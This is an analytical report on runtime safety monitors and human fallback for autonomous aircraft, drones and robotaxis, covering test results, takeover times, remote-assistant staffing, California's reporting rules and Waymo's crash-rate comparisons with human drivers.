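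Collins Aerospace used badly trained networks to test its monitors. One network, trained only on morning images, guided the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another, trained only on afternoon images, guided it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The design estimates the aircraft's sideways position in three ways that do not use the network. One monitor adds up GPS velocity over time, another finds the centreline with a conventional vision algorithm, and the third adds up accelerations when the other two are unavailable. A selector uses the estimate with the highest confidence. The aircraft then continues normally, slows or halts. Slowing is useful because halting on a runway is dangerous. Braking at 2 m/s², an aircraft needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s but only about 6 metres from 5 m/s, so a slowed aircraft can keep rolling while the estimates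 improve. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and the aircraft uses this check to resume normal taxiing after a temporary intervention.

The three estimates are not fully independent, because the vision monitor periodically corrects the GPS position and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two. A wrong vision estimate can therefore spread to both. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

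NASA's He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, used a flight simulator to find the conditions under which a centerline-tracking network fails. One run down the runway took about three minutes, so 1,000 runs would take 50 hours. Their software therefore chose each new run to reveal as much as possible about the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

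A network trained on images from 9 a.m. did best around noon and poorly after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The monitor therefore restricts taxiing to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., which still seems to allow half an hour after performance begins to drop. Dirt on the lens mattered much more in some places than in others. The network with better overall performance failed when dirt covered a few critical spots, while a second network was less sensitive. When dirt covers one of those spots, the monitor switches to the second network, and if neither network is adequate, it switches to a conventional fallback.

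The monitor ignores brief violations to avoid raising too many false alarms. One rule lets the aircraft be right of the line and pointing further right for up to ten seconds. At 5 m/s and an angle of 5 degrees, the aircraft would move another 4.4 metres towards the edge in that time, more than a third of the 40 feet (12 metres) of deviation that the study allowed. He and Schumann measured the effect of light and dirt on the networks but did not count how often the monitor intervened or missed a failure. A low failure rate for the network in the morning is therefore little evidence of how well the monitor would catch the network's failures in glare.

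### Interventions on a simulated road

Tsai and Hariri counted interventions when they injected faulty mission commands into a driving simulator (see the section on proofs). The table gives results from 108 runs for each method. ORCA is a published method for avoiding collisions between moving vehicles.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Runs with fault detected | Runs entering a restricted area | Interventions per run |
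|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| ORCA | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Mission rules, no look-ahead | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and driving safety, with look-ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

ORCA intervened most often, yet its vehicles entered restricted areas in more runs than vehicles without any monitor, perhaps because they swerved into those areas to avoid traffic. The test conditions favoured the new monitor, since the injected faults were of a kind that a driving-safety monitor cannot detect. In a smaller trial with 36 runs per method, in which a neural network issued the commands, the new monitor raised mission success from 28% to 75%.

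Thirty runs still failed with the new monitor. The fallback activated in all of them, and 24 ended in a driving-safety failure, such as coming too close to another vehicle. Detection was late or absent in only nine. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures, and a fallback that only slows down and keeps its lane can do little in such traffic. Improving the recovery function would therefore have helped more than improving the detector.

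Tsai and Hariri also ran the monitor without faults to see how often it rejected good commands. The rate was 8% when the monitor looked four steps ahead, the setting they recommend. At one command a second, that would mean 288 needless rejections an hour. The rate rose to 11% at six steps but fell to 2% at eight, which is hard to explain except by chance. Every mission success rate in this part of the experiment is a multiple of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six runs per setting.

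### Flight tests with several monitors

Flight tests can reveal aircraft behavior that a simulation's programmer did not expect. NASA has tested the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, the multi-monitor design behind the ranking of consequences described earlier, on real aircraft. The architecture has a separate monitor for each safety task, such as avoiding terrain or staying inside a geofence. Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one that does everything. With several monitors, the switch has to choose among more than two options.

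Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes flight tests on a small drone that began in May 2017. In one demonstration, the drone was following waypoints near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The waypoint, geofence and ground-collision functions issued conflicting commands, and the switch gave control to each in turn. This tested the switch because the monitors did not coordinate with one another. The demonstration shows that the design can resolve such a conflict, but its reliability can't be judged without knowing the number of runs.

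*Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes NASA's plan to hand control of a 120-pound drone to the software in stages. At first, the software only reads the sensors. Next, a person triggers each avoidance manoeuvre, and engineers measure how much space it takes. They use those measurements to set the point at which the software must act by itself to avoid terrain and other aircraft. They add the remaining monitors last. When the pandemic stopped flying, the team connected the flight hardware to a simulator. This tests the real processor and software, but the simulator generates all the sensor signals, so the test leaves out any noise or delay that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

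A later version ran on two different Sikorsky helicopters between March 2022 and October 2023. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes staged encounters in which the two aircraft flew towards a conflict and the software had to keep them apart. Software-controlled flight paths made the encounters repeatable, which lets testers compare two versions of a monitor in nearly the same situation. The collision-avoidance software worked, according to the magazine Aerospace America. But in some manoeuvres the helicopters showed automation-induced oscillation, in which the automation's corrections keep the aircraft swinging about its intended path. A collision monitor can trigger correctly and still switch the aircraft to a controller that causes this oscillation.

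Baccheschi and colleagues recommend applying runtime assurance to the test itself by running experimental software inside a certified system that limits what the software can do. NASA used a similar arrangement for small drones over urban areas. Ancel and colleagues (2024) describe flight tests in which a monitor ran independently of the unverified autopilot and estimated risk in real time. Either the software or the pilot could start the contingency manoeuvre.

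### Automatic ground collision avoidance in service

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved an unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, has the longest service record. It predicts the aircraft's path from GPS and altitude and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, the system pulls the aircraft up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

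*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, lists the designers' three requirements for the system in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which includes not exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with flying, including low-level missions and close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. This order leads the designers to set the trigger as late as they safely can. In a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, an aircraft loses 100 metres of height every second, so triggering a second early would deny a pilot training at low level 100 metres of usable airspace. If the system kept taking control for no reason, pilots would also have a motive to override it.

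The development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Crews set up the dives, so the recoveries were not a random sample of real emergencies. If they had been, testers could be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than 0.2% of such emergencies. The sample is still far larger than in the other flight tests here. Shapiro gives no count of nuisance triggers.

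By mid-2016, Auto GCAS was on more than 600 F-16s and had four recorded saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, one more of each than an earlier count by the laboratory. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

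These saves are strong evidence that a runtime monitor can prevent deaths in service, since a pilot who is unconscious in a steep dive has almost no other chance of surviving. To establish a success rate, the Air Force would also have to publish how often the system activated, how often it did so needlessly and how many aircraft still hit the ground with it working. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 flies into terrain, but this figure describes capability, and the saves alone cannot confirm it.

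Incomplete statistics once harmed the programme itself. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s, and in 2003 a military physician, Colonel Pete Mapes, reviewed the decision and found that the accident data did not account for flying hours. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Comparing crashes per flying hour on F-16s with and without the system would be similarly useful today.

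The record also provides little evidence about cameras that must recognize people, because the ground collision system compares a position with a map of fixed terrain and uses no learned perception. Detecting people is much harder, even if the recovery function only has to brake.

### Untested conditions and shared failures

A monitor may perform well in thousands of runs and still fail in a condition the tests left out. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) looked for such conditions in the taxiing problem by computing the set of starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The set differed substantially between starts 110, 160 and 210 metres along the runway. It also differed between left and right, because the off-centre camera gave a wider view of the runway from the left. Tests that all started at the same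 distance along the runway could have missed many of these failures, even with many repetitions.

Reliable Robotics tested its detect-and-avoid system at the edge of airport airspace and found that the collision-avoidance algorithm behaved differently there than en route, according to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026). The company considers this appropriate because pilots also adjust their procedures near airports. However, the difference means that a nuisance-alert rate measured in cruise cannot be assumed to hold in the traffic pattern.

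Most of these tests also damage the supervised component but leave the monitor intact. Tsai and Hariri corrupted the vehicle's commands but not its position data. Collins Aerospace trained the network badly but left GPS working. In TaxiNet, the guard relies on neuron values from the same network that makes the error, so an image that misleads the network may also produce values that indicate no problem.

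Testers can include shared failures by covering a camera that two parts of the system use, shifting the map that both rely on, or slowing the processor that both run on. These tests show whether the machine still reaches a safe state, but not how often one cause will disable both parts in service. Engineers need that figure before they can multiply the two parts' failure rates in a safety case.

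## Experiments on operators who are asked to take over or advise

When a machine cannot handle a situation by itself, a person may have to help. That person may be sitting in the vehicle, driving it remotely or responding to its requests for advice, and each role requires different information at a different speed.

| Job | What the operator must know | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Person on board who takes control | Why the system is handing over, how fast the vehicle is going and where other traffic is | A few seconds, then continuous control |
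| Remote driver | Everything a driver on board needs, from a video picture that is already slightly old | Fractions of a second, throughout the drive |
| Remote assistant | The vehicle's question, its surroundings and its planned path | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely |

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. It says a truck follows an assistant's suggestion only if the truck can find a safe way to do so. Aurora wrote this in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff.

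### Taking over from inside the vehicle

In a typical takeover experiment, the automation drives while a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often using a phone or watching a film. An alarm sounds, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, covering 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time across 520 test conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

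Comparisons within the same study show the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s |
| Driver does a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
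| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Request uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

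Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the effects multiply. It predicts a take-over time of 2.15 seconds for a driver who is looking at a fixed screen when an urgent alarm sounds and has no other traffic to consider. Holding the device instead multiplies this by 1.26 and other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, which together give 3.25 seconds. At 30 m/s, the vehicle travels almost 100 metres in that time.

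Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. One driver in 100 would then need more than 8 seconds. The published means leave out people who never reacted. Most of the studies also had each participant take over several times, so their averages may understate the takeover time of someone whose car has driven itself without incident for months.

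A fast takeover can also be a poor one. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. With more time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they act. A driver who swerves after 1.5 seconds without looking may hit a car in the next lane that they could have avoided by taking four seconds.

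The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits it with finding that longer time budgets both lengthen takeover time and improve takeover performance, but the performance result comes from an earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite. According to that review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another review, of 17 studies, 10 seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues caution that their own data cannot establish a safe time budget.

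Even 7 seconds of warning is hard to provide for an unexpected obstacle. A car travelling at 30 m/s with a sensor range of 150 metres reaches a stationary object 5 seconds after first detecting it. The automation therefore has to brake for sudden hazards itself. A distracted person is a more realistic fallback for limits the system can foresee, such as the end of a mapped motorway.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Volunteers know that a simulator cannot hurt them, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a road. The ranking of distractions is therefore more reliable than the exact times.

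### Driving over a delayed link

A remote driver sees the road late, and the vehicle receives the driver's commands late. If the two delays add up to 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres before even an instant reaction takes effect. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that even a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous.

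Delay in the vehicle's own steering adds to the network delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was usually low but could reach 750 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 km/h travels 4.2 metres. The researchers considered the system safe only below that speed. This limit is their judgement based on the steering record, not the result of an experiment comparing crash rates at different speeds.

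*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research indicating that remote operators handle small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay by turning the wheel slightly early, but if the delay jumps between 100 and 500 milliseconds, how early to turn keeps changing.

Researchers can measure how well people cope with delay by varying it in an otherwise identical task. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot along a simulated route at six delay settings, from zero to 500 milliseconds. The researchers recorded the robot's speed and path and the participants' brain activity. Participants had practised without any delay, so the results show how people handle delays they have not trained for, and professional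 remote drivers might do better.

Besides facing delay, a remote driver loses the feel of the vehicle and the wide view from its seat. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) tests whether a view from above, assembled from several sensors, can help. Eighteen people remotely drove a full-size vehicle through an obstacle course three times, each time with a different display. One task was to stop exactly at a line, which is difficult for a driver who cannot judge where the front of the vehicle is. The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour one of them. The participants were about 24 years old on average, and 13 of the 18 had little or no experience of remote driving. They all drove in similar weather and at the same time of day, so the results may not apply to trained staff working in rain or at night.

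Experience seems to make a large difference. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. Safety-related events were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience. Typical problems were braking late for traffic signs and responding impatiently to other road users. At an average of 30 km/h, 200 kilometres takes less than seven hours, so a company could have new staff drive that distance on a closed course first. Some of the improvement may, however, come from weak drivers leaving before they reach 200 kilometres.

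These findings support strict speed limits wherever a company allows remote driving. Tesla's letter to Markey describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a robotaxi out of a compromising position. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, the vehicle travels 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, and several metres more while the operator reacts.

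### Fan-out: how many machines one person can supervise

An assistant who only answers questions can serve more than one machine. Researchers call the number of machines one operator can handle the fan-out and estimate it as

F = N/I + 1

where N is the time a machine can be left alone and I is the time each interaction takes. While one machine works alone for N seconds, the operator has time for N/I interactions with others. The "plus one" is the machine itself, which the operator then returns to. If an inspection drone can work alone for four minutes and each interaction takes 30 seconds, one operator can supervise 240/30 + 1 = 9 drones.

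This result is an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones take turns perfectly and the operator never rests. If the times between requests and the lengths of interactions instead vary randomly (exponentially) around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 57 seconds, with more than two of the nine drones waiting or receiving help on average. With only five drones, the average wait falls to 18 seconds, but the operator is idle almost half the time.

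In Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), Missy Cummings says that monitoring many drones at once can overwhelm operators, but that they also become bored and less alert in quiet periods. Cummings is a former Navy pilot who was among the first researchers to study remote supervision of military drones. Her account draws on military experience and doesn't give a number of drones at which performance drops.

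The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a new scene. If this takes 15 seconds, each interaction lasts 45 seconds and the limit falls from nine drones to six. The formula does not account for deadlines either. A hovering drone with plenty of charge can wait a minute for an answer, but a car stopped in a fast lane may not be able to.

The formula fails most seriously when one cause makes many machines need help at once, which is a common-cause failure of the human fallback. For example, nine drones that lose satellite positioning together may all need the operator within the same few seconds, however long each can usually work alone.

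### A staffing example with Waymo's figures

This example uses the fleet and staff figures Waymo reported in February 2026, about 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty. The number and length of the requests are illustrative assumptions, because the company has not published them.

If each vehicle asks for help once every 30 minutes, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute. At 20 seconds each, these take up 2,000 seconds of work per minute, enough to occupy about 33 assistants. The other 37 are free, so most requests get an immediate answer.

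Now suppose a storm triples the number of requests to 300 a minute. Answering them all would take 100 assistants, but 70 can answer only 210 a minute. The backlog grows by 90 a minute and reaches 900 after ten minutes. If the assistants answer requests in order, a vehicle that asks for help at that point waits more than four minutes (900/210). Even if the request rate then returns to normal, the assistants need about eight more minutes to clear the backlog.

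The queue starts to grow once requests arrive at just over twice the normal rate. If unusual scenes also take twice as long to assess, the 70 assistants can answer only 105 requests a minute, barely more than the normal load. Waymo had such a surge during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The company said a "concentrated spike" in requests had delayed its responses, the Cyprus Mail reported.

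The real workload may be much lower than in the example. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen substantially as the software has improved. But an average rate doesn't show how the system copes with a surge, and in an unfamiliar emergency fewer vehicles may be able to resolve their own requests. Waymo also certifies assistants for particular tasks, so not every assistant can take every request.

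### What Waymo has disclosed

About half of the assistants work in the United States, at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. More complex tasks, such as responding to a collision or dealing with the police, go to a specialist team based entirely in the US. Assistants wait in a shared pool and return to it after answering a request, rather than watching particular cars. This lets one centre take over if another fails.

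Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. The letter adds that advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, including the time an assistant needs to review the request. These figures describe normal service and don't show how long the longest waits are.

Waymo treated the frequency of requests and the ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, although the published totals imply about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty. The fan-out formula gives a maximum of 91 under the assumptions of the staffing example. All seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge any of them could handle.

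Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane on a fast road, a specialist can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used this tool only in training.

Working conditions differ between companies, which may affect how alert their assistants are. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps shifts under eight hours and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

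### Advice, control and the call for federal rules

The companies' main argument for remote assistance is that the vehicle keeps control. Its software checks the suggested path against current sensor data and can reject it, so late or mistaken advice should not cause a collision. If the connection fails, the vehicle can stop or pull over by itself.

Network delay probably matters less than the time an assistant needs to study the scene. Suppose that takes ten seconds. At Waymo's median network delays, the answer reaches the vehicle 10.3 seconds after it sent the image if the assistant is in the US, and 10.5 seconds after if the assistant is in the Philippines. A traffic light may change in either interval, so the vehicle must check it again before moving. Cummings argues that closer assistants would help, and gives the example of a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left when the light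 was yellow in the operator's video but already red on the road. Moving the operator closer would save a fraction of a second, whereas a fresh check by the car would catch the error even after a long delay.

The protection is much weaker when the advice concerns the meaning of a scene. A laser scanner can detect a cyclist in the suggested path, but if the vehicle requested help because it could not determine whether a bus was loading children, it has no independent way to reject a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

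Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. The Cyprus Mail quotes her as saying that remote staff exist for moments when the system does not respond as it should. The staffing example supports her call for backup capacity, because a fleet with twice the staff it normally needs can still develop a four-minute queue. A rule could require a company to show how long vehicles wait when requests triple, without specifying where its assistants work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced that he is preparing a bill with standards for location, delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

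Companies whose vehicles rarely need help could reasonably object that a fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would penalize them. A limit on how long vehicles wait for help avoids this problem, since a company can meet it by hiring staff or improving its software. The limit would not protect a vehicle that does not request help. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, stresses that the driving software must first detect that it needs help.

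### What an escalation request should contain

The experiments and the staffing calculation suggest that a request should have four parts: the machine's state, the question, a deadline, and the action the machine will take if nobody answers. The state helps an operator who has not been watching understand the scene, and a time stamp shows how old the image is. An operator can respond to a specific question faster than to a general alarm. Motional, another robotaxi company, has its vehicles send the context along with a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace.

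The deadline depends on the distance or energy the machine has left. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and asks for help 100 metres before a closed lane. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, and it should stop 5 metres short of the cones, so it must start braking within 7 seconds. Transmission both ways takes half a second, which leaves 6.5 seconds for the request to wait in the queue and the assistant to respond.

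If nobody answers, the car will end up stopped in a live lane. Pulling into a parking bay 40 metres before the cones is a better default, but the car must then start braking after 3.5 seconds, which leaves only 3 seconds for an answer. If the car asked at 200 metres instead, the assistant would have 13 seconds.

The table shows possible requests from three machines. The values are illustrative.

| Part | Car before a closed lane | Drone above an occupied landing site | Warehouse vehicle in a blocked aisle |
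|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10 m/s, 200 metres from the cones, sensors working, current image | Hovering at 40 metres, two minutes of charge above the landing reserve | Stopped, load stable, carton on the floor |
| Question | Cross the solid line to pass the cones? | Land at alternate site A or B? | Approve the detour through aisle 6? |
| Deadline | 13 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Default action | Pull into the parking bay | Fly to A and land if the site is clear; otherwise fly to B | Stay stopped and alert floor staff |

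A default action can be dangerous. Koopman recounts that in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi sent a crash alert to its operations centre, then began to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath before anyone replied. Waymo says in its letter that its cars are also designed to pull over after a collision, whether or not an operator confirms. Pulling over is safe only if the car can rule out that someone is under it or caught on it. Otherwise, it should stay where it is until a person has checked.

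The default must also work when many vehicles use it at once. With a four-minute queue, every car in the closed-lane example would miss its deadline, and the first one would take the parking bay. A dispatch system can help by sorting requests by deadline and grouping those with the same cause. If the traffic lights in a district have failed, one confirmed message to all the cars there can replace hundreds of separate requests. After the blackout, Waymo began adding information about power outages to its cars' software so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

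## What data from deployed fleets show

Fleet records cover ordinary service rather than staged hazards, but most count crashes and contain little information about triggers or fallbacks. Counts also need to be read alongside miles or hours of operation, because a larger fleet will usually have more of every kind of event.

### Disengagement reports

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" once a year. These were events in which the automated mode switched off because the technology had detected a failure, or the test driver took over because safety required it, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The last reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department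 of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

The DMV says disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, although miles per disengagement looks like a safety score. That figure depends heavily on when companies tell their test drivers to take over. Suppose two companies use the same software, and each meets 100 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles. The car could handle 90 of them by itself. If one company's drivers take over every time, it reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles. If the other's drivers wait until the car is clearly failing, it reports one every 10,000 miles and looks ten times better, although its drivers took more risk.

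The count also mixed the runtime layer's successes with its failures. It recorded one disengagement when a monitor detected a dead sensor and handed control to the driver, and also when a driver took over because the car had overlooked a cyclist and the monitor had missed the error. The reports left out commercial service, where companies did not have to report disengagements.

### What California has counted since April 2026

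Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 replaced disengagement reports with reports of more specific events. The table follows the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the Assembly's overview.

| Report | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests and commercial driverless services |
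| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over | Tests with a driver; commercial cars that rely on a person as fallback |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, on a road posted at 35 mph or more | Tests only, with or without a driver |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | All of them |

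Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026. The first quarterly reports from commercial services were due by 30 September, and a single quarter of data cannot show a trend.

The new reports are much closer to a record of the runtime layer, because an immobilization is usually a fallback that ended badly. But they leave out cars that lose a sensor and park on the shoulder, so nobody can calculate what share of fallbacks succeed. They also leave out cars that block a lane for twenty minutes and then drive on by themselves. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, but eventually completed their trips. Many of those stops might therefore not qualify as immobilizations today.

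The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways to clear a car from the lane, although the definition of an immobilization covers only cars that someone retrieves or drives. One company might therefore report such cases while another leaves them out. Companies can give the cause only in the free-text narrative. The form also has a code for several cars of one manufacturer stopping together, but it applies only if they block a lane within 50 metres of each other. The code may therefore not cover the kind of common-cause failure that matters most to a city, such as a power cut that stops a hundred cars at a hundred different junctions.

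The reporting threshold in the hard-braking rule is fairly low. A car braking at just over 5 m/s² meets it after about 0.6 seconds. Companies must report the place, the loss of speed and the type of object the system perceived. They do not have to report whether the object was really there, so the reports cannot be used to identify nuisance triggers. The rule does not cover streets with limits below 35 mph, or passenger services operating under a commercial permit.

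### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate any other company's crash rate (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute is a research body funded by car insurers.

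In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 in which the automation was engaged. They judged only 22% serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo compares its record with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

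| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer | 59% to 75% |

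The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the crash counts, which are about three, 183 and 64. They allow for chance in those counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. An earlier peer-reviewed paper from Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), gives intervals by type of crash. In 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

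IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which agrees closely with the other analysis. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage data and the crash reports that companies file.

The choice of human benchmark affects the results more than chance does. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The human rate also varies widely between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the reduction would be 73% against the Los Angeles benchmark of 2.49. IIHS, which counted all police-reportable crashes, found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample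 was small.

Waymo can also avoid some of the most dangerous driving by suspending service in storms, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through them. The company says it cannot adjust for time of day with the available mileage data. But the reduction in injury crashes is too large for any one of these corrections to erase, so it is good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate.

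Crash rates are more informative than raw counts. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo, but without each company's mileage these figures cannot show which companies crash more often per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as its fleet grew. Waymo's overall crash rate, however, fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may come from a 2025 federal rule change that let companies stop reporting many minor scrapes.

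None of these comparisons measures the runtime layer directly. A car with an excellent planner that its monitor rarely has to correct could have the same crash rate as a car with a mediocre planner that its monitor corrects every day.

### Few injuries and many blocked lanes

Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose that the cars also block a lane 100 times per million miles, and that one blockage in 1,000 leads to an injury crash. That would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Even if Waymo's figure included none of these, the total would be 0.77, about 80% below the human rate, although the cars would block lanes more than 100 times as often as they had injury crashes.

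Software that stops a car whenever its confidence is low can reduce the number of people hit but obstruct more traffic. Crash statistics omit much of the harm from these obstructions, such as delays to ambulances.

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out crashes between other drivers who are trying to get round a stopped robotaxi. The company's reason for this rule is sound, because police data also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, and counting them on one side only would skew the result. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In two of them nobody hit the Waymo, and one of those happened beside a Waymo that had stopped in a freeway lane.

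Regulators also act on events that involve no crash. California barred Waymo from freeways after the company's cars entered active construction zones. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Sudden stops and rear-end collisions

If monitors often brake for no reason, other drivers are likely to hit automated cars from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to a study the Assembly cites. In the review by Understanding AI, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 crashes.

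These shares are weaker evidence than they look. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, and rear-ended others 91% less often. Rear-end crashes make up a high share mainly because other kinds have fallen further. Of the 48 crashes, 24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light, where a human driver would also have stopped. Only a couple followed possible phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

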